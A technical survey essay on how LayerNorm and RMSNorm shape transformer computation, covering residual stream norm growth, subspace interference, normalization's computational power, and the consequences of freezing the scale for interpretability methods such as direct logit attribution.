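*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives a more general argument for the same two properties. Suppose a function $N$ gives the same output for $x$ and $\alpha x$, for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating $N(\alpha x) = N(x)$ with respect to $x$ gives $J(\alpha x) = J(x)/\alpha$, and differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $J(x)\,x = 0$. This covers LayerNorm and RMSNorm when $\epsilon$ is zero. When $\epsilon$ is positive, LayerNorm's derivative along a centered $x$ is $\epsilon/\sigma^2$ times its derivative in other directions, or about one hundred-thousandth at a scale of 1.

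Buehlmaier tested how far this holds for a whole transformer block. He studied looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly. Each pass keeps a fixed fraction of the previous state, called the carry, and adds the block's output. He used an untrained block with 16 tokens and 32 entries per vector. He ran the loop until the state stopped changing, then multiplied the vectors entering the block by factors as small as 0.003. At each size he computed the block's sensitivity, the largest factor by which it can magnify a small change in its input.

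The sensitivity ranged from 0.24 to 981. Its product with the smallest standard deviation among the tokens' vectors stayed between 2.2 and 4.2, so the inverse relationship held closely for the entire block. The relationship isn't exact, because a block contains two normalization layers with an addition between them. It broke down when he shrank only the state. The loop adds the original input to the state on every pass, which kept the sum from shrinking with the state, so the sensitivity leveled off near 4.

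In the settled loop, raising the carry, the share of the state kept on each pass, makes the state longer and the block less sensitive. In one example, raising it from 0.3 to 0.95 cut the sensitivity from 1.63 to 0.12. Shorter vectors made the block more sensitive. When Buehlmaier shrank the vectors until their entries had a standard deviation of 0.004, small disturbances grew up to 147-fold over the next eight passes, although every disturbed run later returned to the same settled state.

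He also checked a consequence of centering. Because the block ignores the mean of a token's vector, the loop should shrink any shift in that mean by exactly the carry on each pass. The measured rates matched this prediction to within 0.000001 for all 16 tokens. These measurements come from very small, untrained LayerNorm blocks, so they are weak evidence about large models. But the inverse relationship for a single normalization layer is a theorem, so it holds at any size.

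### How long residual stream vectors are

In an ordinary language model, the length of the residual stream vector changes from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured this length at every layer of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on dozens of prompts. It grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. If a head writes a vector at layer 5 and nothing changes it afterwards, that vector is about a fifth as large in the normalized input at layer 41 as it was at layer 5.

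They found similar exponential growth over long stretches of most other models they tried. Growth was faster than exponential in GPT-2 small and in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of it. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream's norm shrank over part of the network.

Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation for the growth, which they offer as a guess, is that normalization makes it hard for a layer to erase a vector $v$ from the stream. The layer would have to write exactly $-v$, but its input contains $v/\sigma$ and it has no direct access to $\sigma$, so it can't easily match the size of $v$. Writing new information 4.5 percent larger at each layer is simpler and makes old information fade. They think the shrinking EleutherAI streams suggest that some models can predict the scale well enough to partially cancel old vectors.

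They considered two explanations for the growth. Later layers might have larger weights, or the direction of the stream might carry some signal, such as the number of features present, that leads later layers to write more. The attention weights of GPT-2 XL supported the first explanation, because the matrices its heads use to copy information grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. To test the MLPs, they fed random normalized vectors into each layer. The outputs grew at the expected rate from layer 30 to layer 43, but they were much larger than the MLPs' real outputs, and random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real ones. None of the MLPs' individual weight matrices or biases grew at that rate, so the growth of the MLP outputs remained unexplained.

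The stream grows much faster than it would if each layer's output were uncorrelated with the existing stream, so the outputs must point partly along it. The Jacobian shows that this part of the output, on its own, makes no difference to the next layer's normalized input, because it leaves the stream's direction unchanged. But it does lengthen the stream, so everything that later layers add has less effect on the normalized input.

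The first position, where researchers often put GPT-2's end-of-text marker, is an exception. The stream there grew extremely fast in the early layers and then followed a different curve. A token in the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text that starts with that token. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the model can therefore learn the vector's exact size and cancel parts of it. They found similarly irregular curves at padding positions, which fill up short texts to a common length. They left the first position out of their averages. An average scale that includes it may misrepresent all the other positions.

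### One divisor for every subspace

The scale also varies between tokens at the same depth, which could disrupt circuits. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) develops this argument with the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, the circuit predicts "Potter". One of its heads has to find the previous token by position alone.

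Suppose that a stream vector is a sum of parts that hold different kinds of information, such as a token's position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. Suppose also that these parts lie in linearly independent subspaces, so that for each part there is a fixed matrix that extracts it from the sum. Without normalization, a head could use such a matrix $P_{\text{pos}}$ to obtain the position and nothing else. But a pre-norm model divides the vector before the head's weights act on it. For RMSNorm, leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$, the head obtains

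$$P_{\text{pos}}\,\frac{x}{|x|} = \frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{|x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev}}|}.$$

The numerator depends only on position, but the denominator depends on the whole vector, so changing the token can make the position signal stronger or weaker. No choice of weights for the head can prevent this.

The effect of the rescaling depends on where it occurs. If it affects a query, it multiplies all of that query's scores by the same number, which makes the attention pattern flatter or sharper but doesn't change how the positions rank. If it affects a value, it changes the size of what the head moves. If it affects a key, it changes that key's score relative to the others, so the ranking can change.

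Menary and colleagues call it circuit collapse when a sharply focused head switches to a different token in this way. For example, if a head gives one token a score of 40 and another a score of 36, the softmax puts 98 percent of the attention on the first. If the first key becomes 6 percent shorter and the second 6 percent longer, the scores become 37.6 and 38.2, and the second token gets 64 percent. Small disturbances barely affect such a head, but beyond a certain point it switches abruptly. Multiplying all the scores by a larger number would not prevent the switch, because it depends on their ratio.

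Interference disappears if the length of the full vector never changes. Menary and colleagues show that this happens when every part has a constant length and all the parts are perpendicular, a structure they call orthogonal spheres. The squared length of the full vector is then the sum of the parts' squared lengths, which are all constant. Each part loses one degree of freedom, because only its direction can store information.

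Contrary to their theorem, this structure does not seem necessary, because a model could also use a spare direction to keep the total length constant. Suppose $a$ and $b$ vary freely between $-1$ and $1$ in a stream vector $(a, b, c)$, and the model always writes $c = \sqrt{2 - a^2 - b^2}$. The vector's length is then always $\sqrt{2}$, so the signal to a head that uses only the first entry does not depend on $b$, even though neither $a$ nor $b$ has a constant length.

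Menary and colleagues tested their predictions on small transformers that they trained to add and subtract integers. The main model had 10 layers and a stream of 512 entries. For each head, they measured the lengths of the vectors it attended to, relative to the head's median and weighted by attention. They excluded the token that opens each sequence because its length often differed from the rest. In the main model, 90 percent of the lengths were within 20 percent of the median, and in two variants the range was roughly 30 percent. They compared these with models that normalize the queries, keys and values after the head's weights have acted, and so don't need constant lengths. The vectors in those models varied more, though in one variant only slightly. This fits the prediction that pre-norm pushes a model toward similar lengths, though lengths that vary by 20 percent are far from constant.

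In the trained pre-norm models, adding 1 percent random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and values in every layer cut the main model's accuracy by roughly 10 percent and one variant's by more than 20 percent. Noise of this size in the queries and keys hardly affected sharply focused heads, and most of the loss came from heads that spread their attention. When each layer was disturbed separately to measure circuit collapse, 1 percent of the focused attention patterns switched to another token at a noise level of 11 percent in the main model, and at 7.5 and 5.5 percent in the variants.

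These experiments show how much harm a change in length can do, but not that information in one subspace causes such changes in a head that uses another. Menary and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed interference directly. In their results, the natural variation seems mostly harmless. Random noise of 1 percent damages the main model, yet its vectors naturally vary by up to 20 percent, and it still predicts 91.4 percent of the answer tokens correctly. Training presumably adapted the model's weights to the natural variation, which, unlike random noise, depends on the input in a regular way.

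Models with normalization after the weights also give little support to the interference hypothesis. Menary and colleagues expected interference to be a problem mainly on unfamiliar inputs, which contain new combinations of information. The two designs did about equally well on familiar sums. On sums of seven to nine numbers, longer than any in training, the pre-norm model got 66.7 percent of answer tokens right and the alternative got 46.8 percent. The alternative also learned much less sharply focused attention, which confounds the comparison. A more direct test would be to change one kind of information in a trained language model's stream, such as a token's identity, and measure the response of a head that depends only on position.

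## What a normalization layer can compute

A claim that a normalization layer performs a calculation may rest on evidence that suitable weights exist, that gradient descent finds them, or that a large language model relies on them. There are many existence proofs, but most training experiments use very small networks, and there is little evidence from large language models.

### A saturating curve, a bump and XOR

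The simplest cases divide a vector by its length. RMSNorm differs from this only by the constant factor $\sqrt{d}$, which the next layer's weights can absorb. Suppose an earlier layer has put a number $x$ in one entry and the constant 1 in another. Normalization gives

$$\frac{(x,\,1)}{\sqrt{x^2+1}} = \left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+1}},\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}\right).$$

The first output is a saturating curve, much like the activation functions of older neural networks. It is 0.71 at $x = 1$ and 0.95 at $x = 3$, and never reaches 1. The second output is a bump that equals 1 at $x = 0$ and falls toward zero on both sides.

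The bump is enough to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No linear function followed by a threshold can compute it. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 or $-1$, and let the earlier layer write their sum as $x$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x = x_1 + x_2$ | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.447 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.447 |

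If the next layer subtracts 0.7 from the second output, the result is positive exactly when the inputs differ. The second entry was 1 in all four cases before the division, so the differences in the second output come entirely from the scale. With a frozen scale, the second output would be the same in all four cases.

LayerNorm needs a third entry to do this, because centering removes one dimension. The earlier layer can write $x$ along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and the constant along $(1,1,-2)/\sqrt{6}$. These directions are perpendicular to each other and to the all-ones vector, so centering leaves the vector unchanged and the division works as before. With only two entries, LayerNorm can output only a sign, turning $(x, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$ for every positive $x$ and into $(-1, 1)$ for every negative $x$.

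In a transformer, the layer divides by the scale of the whole residual stream, which makes the effect much weaker. Suppose the rest of the stream gives the vector a length of 10. The second output is then 0.100 when the inputs differ and 0.098 when they agree. The next layer can magnify this 2 percent gap with large weights, but the magnified signal is useless if the rest of the stream varies in length by more than 2 percent between tokens. In the arithmetic models of Menary and colleagues, vector lengths commonly varied by up to 20 percent around the median. A model could compute XOR this way only if $x$ made up a substantial part of the vector or the rest of the vector had a nearly constant length.

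### Stretching and folding

Winsor explored such shapes in 2022 in *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, an illustrated post with an interactive notebook, written at the AI safety company Conjecture. Winsor starts with points spread evenly around a circle, moves them with a linear map or a shift, and then normalizes them.

Stretching the circle horizontally before normalizing moves the points toward its left and right ends. With a fivefold stretch, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0.5 ends up with one of 0.94. The new coordinate approximates the sign of the original, and Winsor suggests that a model could use this to reduce a temperature to "hot" or "cold".

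Shifting the circle sideways before normalizing folds it. After a shift of 2, the whole circle lies to the right of the origin, within 30 degrees of the horizontal axis. Its leftmost and rightmost points both lie on that axis, so normalization gives both a horizontal coordinate of 1. The points between them get smaller values, down to 0.87. The result resembles an absolute value, which could separate extreme temperatures from ordinary ones.

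Winsor then trained small networks whose only nonlinear step was normalization. One, three neurons wide with two normalization steps, learned to separate two interleaved spirals. It moved one class into a cap on a sphere and the other into a ring around the cap, so that a flat plane could almost separate them. A deeper network nearly separated two classes in a sphere cut into eight parts, where neighboring parts belonged to opposite classes. The loss fell in sudden steps both times. One of Winsor's guesses was that when a fold is nearly complete, a small change in the weights can move points from one side of the circle to the other.

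So gradient descent can find folds, at least in tiny networks with no other nonlinearity. Winsor also wrote that an MLP with LayerNorm as its activation function can solve MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A reader asked whether any paper supported this. Even if true, it would be weak evidence, since a linear classifier already gets about 92 percent of MNIST right.

In the discussion under the post, another commenter believed that researchers had found small transformers using LayerNorm for nontrivial computation, but thought that little was known about full-scale models. The commenter named two possible sources but warned that they were from memory and might be wrong, so the comment is only a lead. One was Neel Nanda's recorded experiment on a toy transformer without position embeddings, which learned to predict the previous token and so had to work out positions itself. Nanda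 doesn't credit LayerNorm with this in his written summary. The other was work by Stefan Heimersheim and Kajetan Janiak on four-layer attention-only transformers. In large language models, the best-documented use of LayerNorm is controlling confidence through the final scale.

### Networks with no other nonlinearity

Winsor's networks solved a few chosen puzzles. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*. For any $m$ data points and any assignment of two labels to them, some network made only of linear maps and LayerNorm labels every point correctly. It needs only three neurons per layer, and its number of LayerNorm layers grows in proportion to $m$.

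LayerNorm on three entries can reproduce division by length on two, so the proof takes place in a plane. A first linear map puts all the points at different positions on a horizontal line. Each layer then does the following:

1. Take the leftmost point and the nearest point to its right that has the same label.
2. Shift the line sideways until the midpoint between these two is at zero, and raise it to a height of half their distance. Seen from the origin, the two points now lie 45 degrees to either side of the vertical.
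3. Divide every point by its length. The chosen points land on the unit circle at the same height, 0.71.
4. Keep only the heights and use them as positions on a new line, where the two points have merged.

The last step also merges any other two points that lie equally far to the left and right of the midpoint. Both lie between the chosen points, since no point is further left than the leftmost one. All points between the chosen ones have the other label, so a merge never mixes labels. The process can stop when the leftmost point contains its whole class, because a threshold then separates it from the rest.

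Two layers can separate points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 with labels A, B, A and B. The first layer shifts the line so that zero is midway between the A points, raises it to height 1 and normalizes, which gives the points heights of 0.71, 1, 0.71 and 0.45. Both A points are now at 0.71, with one B point above and one below. The second layer maps both B points to 0.71 and both A points to 0.998, so any threshold between these values separates the classes.

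Each layer removes at least one distinct position, so $m$ points need at most $m-2$ LayerNorm layers. It follows that networks with three neurons per layer and $L$ LayerNorm layers have a VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way, of at least $L+2$. With more than two labels, a merge can accidentally combine points from different classes, so Ni and colleagues add layers that first break the symmetry, for a total of at most $2m$ layers.

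The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Labeling a thousand points could take 998 layers, each set up for one particular pair, and the proof gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find those weights. Ni and colleagues call their capacity results very loose.

They gave random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how many of the labels a network could memorize through training. The best linear classifier reached 18.5 percent, and a network of linear maps and LayerNorm with 256 neurons per layer reached 55.9 percent. Networks with batch normalization instead of LayerNorm never beat the linear classifier, as one would expect of a layer that is affine after training. On MNIST with random labels, LayerNorm raised the best accuracy only from 15.4 to 19.4 percent, and networks below a certain depth did not beat the linear classifier.

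Splitting each layer's neurons into groups and normalizing each group separately helped much more. With eight layers and 32 groups of eight neurons, some networks memorized every random label in both datasets. Ni and colleagues also removed every activation function from a ResNet, a standard image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. It classified 39.3 percent of the test images correctly with batch normalization, 62.9 percent with LayerNorm, and 86.7 percent when the 128 channels at each image position were normalized in 16 groups. With 64 groups of two, accuracy fell to 10 percent, which is chance level. LayerNorm on two entries outputs only their signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient passes back through it.

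Grouping made little difference in models that kept their activation functions. A translation transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 35.0 to 35.2, and a small image transformer's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 89.3 percent. The extra nonlinearity seems to add little when a network already has many other nonlinearities.

### One normalization layer, one bend

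Grouping helps because a network with a single normalization unit between two linear maps cannot approximate every continuous function, however wide the unit is. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation*. Their counterexample is $\cos(\pi x)$, and every such network differs from it by at least 1 at some input.

The reason is visible in the formula. For a single input $x$, every entry of the vector before normalization is a linear function of $x$, so its squared length is quadratic. Apart from an added constant, the network's output is

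$$\frac{ax+b}{\sqrt{px^2+qx+r}}.$$

The $x^2$ terms in the numerator of the derivative cancel, leaving $(\tfrac{1}{2}aq - bp)\,x + (ar - \tfrac{1}{2}bq)$. This crosses zero at most once, so the output can change direction at most once. To differ from the cosine by less than 1, the output would have to be positive where the cosine is 1 and negative where it is $-1$. Over four consecutive whole numbers, that requires at least two changes of direction.

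Many small units side by side do not have this limit. Each unit of three or more entries can reproduce $x/\sqrt{x^2+1}$ exactly, so a row of units can compute anything that a row of neurons with that activation function can. Ni and colleagues need 51 units to approximate a function on the interval from 0 to 1 to within 0.01 everywhere, if its slope never exceeds 1.

A standard transformer uses a single normalization unit for the whole residual stream, so a normalization layer contributes one bend for each input direction. In GPT-2 small, the MLP after it has 3,072 neurons, each with its own bend. The scale still matters because it multiplies the next layer's entire input. But because normalization adds so few bends, a model is unlikely to use it to compute elaborate functions when its MLPs can do so more easily.

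Normalization can also make a network weaker. One way it can do this is by discarding scale, since dividing a vector by its length makes $x$ and $2x$ look the same unless the vector also contains something like the constant 1 in $(x, 1)$. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) proves that an ordinary MLP with one RMSNorm or LayerNorm inserted next to its activation function can need extra neurons to compute the same function as the original MLP.

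### Equal attention and unselectable keys

None of these networks has attention. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, studied how LayerNorm's centering and division each affect the attention layer that follows.

After centering, every vector is perpendicular to the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$. If a head's query points along $\mathbf{1}$, its score with each of these vectors is zero, so the head attends to all tokens equally. This makes averaging easy to learn. Brody and colleagues tested this on a majority task, in which the model receives 50 tokens of 20 types and must output the most frequent type. They trained a one-layer transformer with a single head and 584 parameters, ten times with full LayerNorm and ten times without centering. Both versions learned the task, but the version without centering took three times as many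 steps. With centering, the queries turned toward $\mathbf{1}$ during training, as expected.

Centering is linear, so this result is about how easily a model learns, not what it can represent. Any head attends equally to all available positions if its query and key matrices are zero.

Division affects which tokens a head can single out. Attention scores are linear in the keys, so a key inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex region that contains them, can never score higher than all of them. Brody and colleagues call such keys unselectable. After division, all vectors lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere lies inside the convex hull of other points on it. For example, if the keys are $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$, the middle one is halfway between the others and therefore unselectable. Scaled to length 1, the keys have scores of 0.949, 1 and 0.990 for a unit-length query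 along $(2,1)$, so the middle key scores highest.

To see whether unselectable keys occur in practice, they trained language models with four layers and only eight entries per vector on Wikipedia. In the model without division, 51 percent of the vectors entering the first attention layer were unselectable, as were 32 to 37 percent in the other three. In the model with full LayerNorm, 22 to 45 percent were unselectable before normalization and none afterwards. The zero follows from geometry, but the other figures show that the problem is common in vectors this short. The model with division also had a lower loss, but both were very poor language models, with losses above about 7, roughly equivalent to guessing at random among a thousand tokens.

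Brody and colleagues found these effects mainly in small models. They think that large models find other ways to average and that a vector with many entries rarely falls inside the convex hull of the other vectors. The guarantee also assumes that the query can point in any direction. Each head in GPT-2 small projects its 768-entry input down to 64 dimensions before it compares queries with keys, and a point on a sphere can land inside the convex hull of the others after projection. A head that uses only the first entry of the three normalized keys above gets 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95, so it again cannot select the middle one.

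### Looking up a position

The example with three keys is a small version of a device that theorists use to prove what transformers can compute. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, calls it the layernorm hash. It encodes a whole number $x$ as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{x^2+1}}\;(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1).$$

The dot product of two such codes is largest when the numbers are equal, so a head can find the token at position $q$ by comparing the code of $q$ with the code of each position. The code stays the same when all four entries shrink by a common factor before normalization. A head that averages over the tokens up to position $i$ can easily produce $q/i$ and $1/i$ but not $q$ itself, and normalization recovers the code of $q$ from them, in effect dividing $q/i$ by $1/i$.

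The proofs that use this device depend on two conditions that real models don't meet. First, the layer must normalize only the four entries of the code. A transformer normalizes the whole residual stream, so the other contents would rescale the code by a different amount at each position. *The Transformer Cookbook* therefore adds a matrix before the normalization layer to remove those other contents. Second, attention must always pick the position with the highest score, however narrow the margin. The correct position scores 4. When the head should attend to position 3, position 4 scores 0.012 less, but when it should attend to position 100, position 101 scores only 0.00000002 less, which is too small a difference for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to tell the two scores apart.

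Theorists disagree about normalization's importance largely because they model it differently. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), layer normalization can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how it is modeled. With finite-precision numbers, however, the difference can vanish. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that decoder layers with and without layer normalization can then simulate each other, because a vector of fixed length has finitely many possible values and a wide enough MLP can store LayerNorm's output for each. A vector with 768 entries of 16 bits has up to $2^{12288}$ possible values, so the proof shows what is possible in principle, but not what a real model would do.

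### Learning the power method

Researchers have proved in a few cases that transformers learn to use normalization during training. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, studied a transformer that has to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix $M = XX^{\top}$, where the columns of $X$ are data points. This eigenvector is the direction in which the data extend furthest. The power method finds it by taking a random vector $a$, multiplying it by $M$, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. Each multiplication stretches the part of $a$ along the leading eigenvector the most, so the vector gradually aligns with that eigenvector.

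The model applies one attention layer repeatedly. Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent gives each pass the form

$$a \leftarrow \frac{a + \rho M a}{|a + \rho M a|},$$

where $\rho$ is a number that the weights determine. The extra $a$ comes from the residual connection, which keeps the old vector, while the power method would discard it. During training, $\rho$ grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of steps. The old vector becomes negligible next to $\rho M a$, and the pass approaches an exact step of the power method. The training objective rewards only a good final answer and doesn't mention the power method.

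Wu and colleagues trained single layers to imitate one step of the power method directly. With normalization, the layer can approximate the step as closely as desired. Without it, a large $\rho$ would make the output far too long, so $\rho$ settles at a finite value and part of the old vector always remains. When they apply the trained layer repeatedly, each pass multiplies the error by $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ with normalization and by $(1+\rho\lambda_2)/(1+\rho\lambda_1)$ without it, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest distinct eigenvalues. If $\lambda_1$ were 4, $\lambda_2$ were 2 and $\rho$ settled at 0.5, these factors would be 0.5 and 0.67, and after ten passes the error would be about 18 times as large without normalization as with it.

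A layer that cannot subtract the old vector can instead add a much larger one. Because normalization discards the total length, the old vector then makes up only a small part of the normalized result. Heimersheim and Turner proposed the same mechanism to explain why residual stream vectors in GPT-2 XL grow with depth.

The theorem holds under restrictive assumptions. The attention has no softmax, and normalization, applied after the residual addition, divides by length without centering. The data points have length 1 and a distribution that is the same in every direction, and the proof uses the exact average gradient over that distribution. The starting weights are zero apart from one block, which already connects the data to the vector $a$ in the right way, so the result doesn't cover training from ordinary random weights. Wu and colleagues saw the predicted weight pattern and growth rate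 in experiments that used the same starting weights, 16-dimensional data and ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The layer with normalization reached a loss near zero, while the layers without it leveled off above zero.

Normalization determines what this model learns, but it computes little after training. Each pass is linear in $a$ except for the division, which doesn't change a vector's direction. Freezing every scale would therefore change only the length of the final answer, whereas freezing the scale in the XOR example would erase the answer.

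## Freezing the scale: three procedures and what each makes linear

Most circuit analyses deal with the division by treating the scale as a constant, which researchers call freezing. Freezing can mean saving the scales the model computes on one text and reusing them for that text, replacing each layer's scale with an average over many texts, or leaving the model unchanged and only stopping gradients from flowing through the scale. These three procedures can give different answers when a component of the model changes.

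### Cached scale, average constant, blocked gradient

To cache the scales, a researcher runs the model on a text and saves the divisor of every normalization layer at every token position. GPT-2 small has 25 of these layers, so a text of 100 tokens gives 2,500 divisors. All further calculations on that text use the saved divisors, which makes each normalization layer an affine map at each position. The model's output on the text is unchanged because these are the divisors it would compute anyway. Each new text needs its own set of divisors.

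Ferrando and colleagues write out the matrix of this map, which combines centering, gain and the factor $1/\sigma$. They treat activations as row vectors, and in that convention their printed matrix incorrectly applies the gain before centering. For the vector $(3, 1)$ and gain $(0.5, 3)$ from the folding example, it gives $(-0.75, 0.75)$, while the real layer computes $(0.5, -3)$ before adding the offset. Swapping the gain and centering factors fixes the formula.

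If the scale is replaced by an average, a normalization layer divides by the same number for every text. Heimersheim calculated these averages for GPT-2 small from 16 texts, with a separate constant for the first position, where the vectors are much longer. The normalization layers are then the same affine maps on all texts, so the coefficients of paths through the model, such as $1/(s_1 s_f)$, no longer depend on the input.

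But replacing each scale with a constant changes the model. When Heimersheim replaced every scale in GPT-2 small at once, the loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, and fine-tuning did not fix it. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The scales vary little between most tokens, but a constant divisor no longer corrects a vector that is too long, so errors probably build up from layer to layer. Replacing the scales gradually during fine-tuning avoids the breakdown.

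Blocking the gradient means marking the scale as a constant for the backward pass, the step in which deep learning libraries compute derivatives. The model still computes a fresh scale and divides by it on every run, but the derivative leaves out how the scale changes with the input. For a folded layer, the derivative is then $P/\sigma$.

| Procedure | Output on the original text | Output after a researcher changes a component | What becomes linear |
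|---|---|---|---|
| Cached scale | Same as the real model's | Uses the old scale | Each normalization layer, on that text |
| Average constant | Differs from the real model's | Uses the average scale | Each normalization layer, on all texts |
| Blocked gradient | Same as the real model's | Same as the real model's | Only the derivative calculation |

Caching the scale and blocking its gradient are easy to confuse because they give identical derivatives on the original text, but they differ when someone edits an activation and reruns the model. Software that only blocks gradients will therefore compute attributions with a frozen scale but run interventions with a recomputed one.

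The literature doesn't always distinguish the procedures. Heimersheim says three earlier papers, including Anthropic's 2023 work on dictionary learning, froze the scale at an average constant. Baroni and colleagues cite the same three papers for approximating the scale as a constant, which could also describe a cached scale. GPT-2 small fails with average constants, but that isn't evidence against cached scales, which reproduce its output exactly. Nor does that exact match show that the model could do without live scales.

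### What else has to stay fixed

Freezing the normalization scales does not by itself make a transformer linear. Only the final normalization layer and the unembedding lie between the last residual stream vector and the logits, so freezing one scale per position makes that step linear. An analysis that starts earlier also has to account for the nonlinearities in attention and MLPs.

An attention head remains nonlinear with frozen scales because its attention pattern still depends on the residual stream. Fixing the pattern as well, as Elhage and colleagues do for path expansion, makes the head linear, and the scale then affects only the values.

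An MLP's activation function is harder to avoid. One option is to stop at the neuron's input, which is linear in the stream once the scale is frozen. Another is to fix part of the activation function. ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, so a researcher can record which neurons are on and keep that pattern. Swish multiplies its input $z$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, which the researcher can also hold at its observed value. At $z = 2$ this factor is 0.88, which gives the correct output of 1.76. But the real function has a slope of 1.09 there, while the frozen version has a slope of 0.88, so it underestimates the effect of a small change. A third option is to replace the MLP with a network that is easier to analyze.

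Biases and offsets contribute constant terms but still allow a linear analysis. An exact decomposition has to list these terms separately, or the other components' contributions won't add up to the output.

### A share of the output is not a prediction

Suppose the final residual stream vector $x$ is a sum of component outputs $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and let $u$ be the row of the folded unembedding for one token. Leaving out any bias, the token's logit is

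$$\frac{u\cdot x}{\sigma(x)} = \sum_i \frac{u\cdot c_i}{\sigma(x)}.$$

This identity is exact, and each term is a component's share of the logit on this input. However, removing component $c$ changes the logit to $u\cdot(x-c)/\sigma(x-c)$, and the identity does not determine the new divisor $\sigma(x-c)$, only $\sigma(x)$ appears in it.

Suppose a stream with four entries has two components, $a = (3, 3, -3, -3)$ and $b = (4, -4, 4, -4)$, and $u = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. Both components have mean zero, so centering has no effect. Their sum is $(7, -1, 1, -7)$, whose squared entries average 25, so the scale is 5. Since $u\cdot a = 12$ and $u\cdot b = 0$, the logit is $12/5 = 2.4$, and the shares of $a$ and $b$ are 2.4 and 0.

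Removing $b$ leaves $a$, which has a scale of 3, so the logit rises to $12/3 = 4$. Although $b$ has a share of zero, it had lowered the logit by 1.6 solely by lengthening the vector. Removing $a$ instead reduces the logit to 0, because $b$ is perpendicular to $u$.

The ordinary gradient takes the scale's response into account. In this example it is

$$\frac{u}{5} - \frac{12}{5}\cdot\frac{x}{100} = (0.032,\ 0.224,\ -0.224,\ -0.032),$$

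where 100 is the squared length of $x$. Its dot product with $b$ is $-1.54$, so it predicts that removing $b$ will raise the logit by 1.54. The table compares this with the true change, with the prediction from the cached scale of 5, and with the prediction from an average constant that happens to be 4. Blocking the gradient at the scale leaves only $u/5$, which gives the same numbers as the cached scale.

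| Change | True change in logit | Cached scale (5) | Average constant (4) | Gradient with live scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $b$ | +1.60 | 0 | 0 | +1.54 |
| Remove $a$ | −2.40 | −2.40 | −3.00 | −1.54 |
| Remove a tenth of $b$ | +0.16 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Remove a tenth of $a$ | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The average constant also gives a starting logit of 3 instead of 2.4. The cached scale predicts the complete removal of $a$ exactly, but only because nothing that remains affects the logit, so the new divisor doesn't matter. For the removal of a tenth of $a$, the cached scale overestimates the effect by almost half. The live gradient is close for both small changes but inaccurate for the complete removal of $a$, because it extrapolates in a straight line while the logit follows a curve.

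A simple rule connects the frozen and live calculations. Suppose any intervention turns $x$ into $x'$. Then

$$\frac{u\cdot x'}{\sigma(x')} = \frac{u\cdot x'}{\sigma(x)}\times\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x')}.$$

The real logit equals the logit predicted with the cached scale, multiplied by the ratio of the old scale to the new one. With $b$ removed, the real logit is $2.4 \times 5/3 = 4$. The ratio is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so freezing the final scale still ranks the tokens correctly after an intervention, and only the gaps between their logits are wrong.

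Suppose the vocabulary has one other token, with the row $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Its logit is 3.2 at first and 0 after $b$ is removed. The frozen and live calculations now both rank the original token first, but the frozen one gives it a probability of 92 percent and the live one 98 percent. This agreement on ranking is guaranteed only at the final normalization layer, and only when the unembedding has no bias. Earlier in the model, a wrong scale changes the inputs of neurons and attention heads, which may then respond differently.

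### Direct logit attribution and transcoders

Baroni and colleagues define direct logit attribution as a component's output after the final normalization layer, with the scale cached from the full run, times the unembedding. They calculate the direct effect differently, by subtracting the component from the final stream vector and normalizing again. In the terms used here, the first is a frozen-scale effect and the second a live-scale effect. For $b$ they are 0 and $-1.6$, and for $a$ they are both 2.4. The frozen-scale effects always add up to the logit, apart from constant terms. The live-scale effects of $a$ and $b$ add up to only 0.8, so they don't decompose the logit. Baroni and colleagues found large differences between the two measures in GPT-2 small.

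Attribution patching normally uses the ordinary gradient, which accounts for how the scale changes with the input. It would therefore give $b$ an effect of about $-1.54$, where direct logit attribution gives 0, although both methods have the form of a dot product between a component and a fixed vector.

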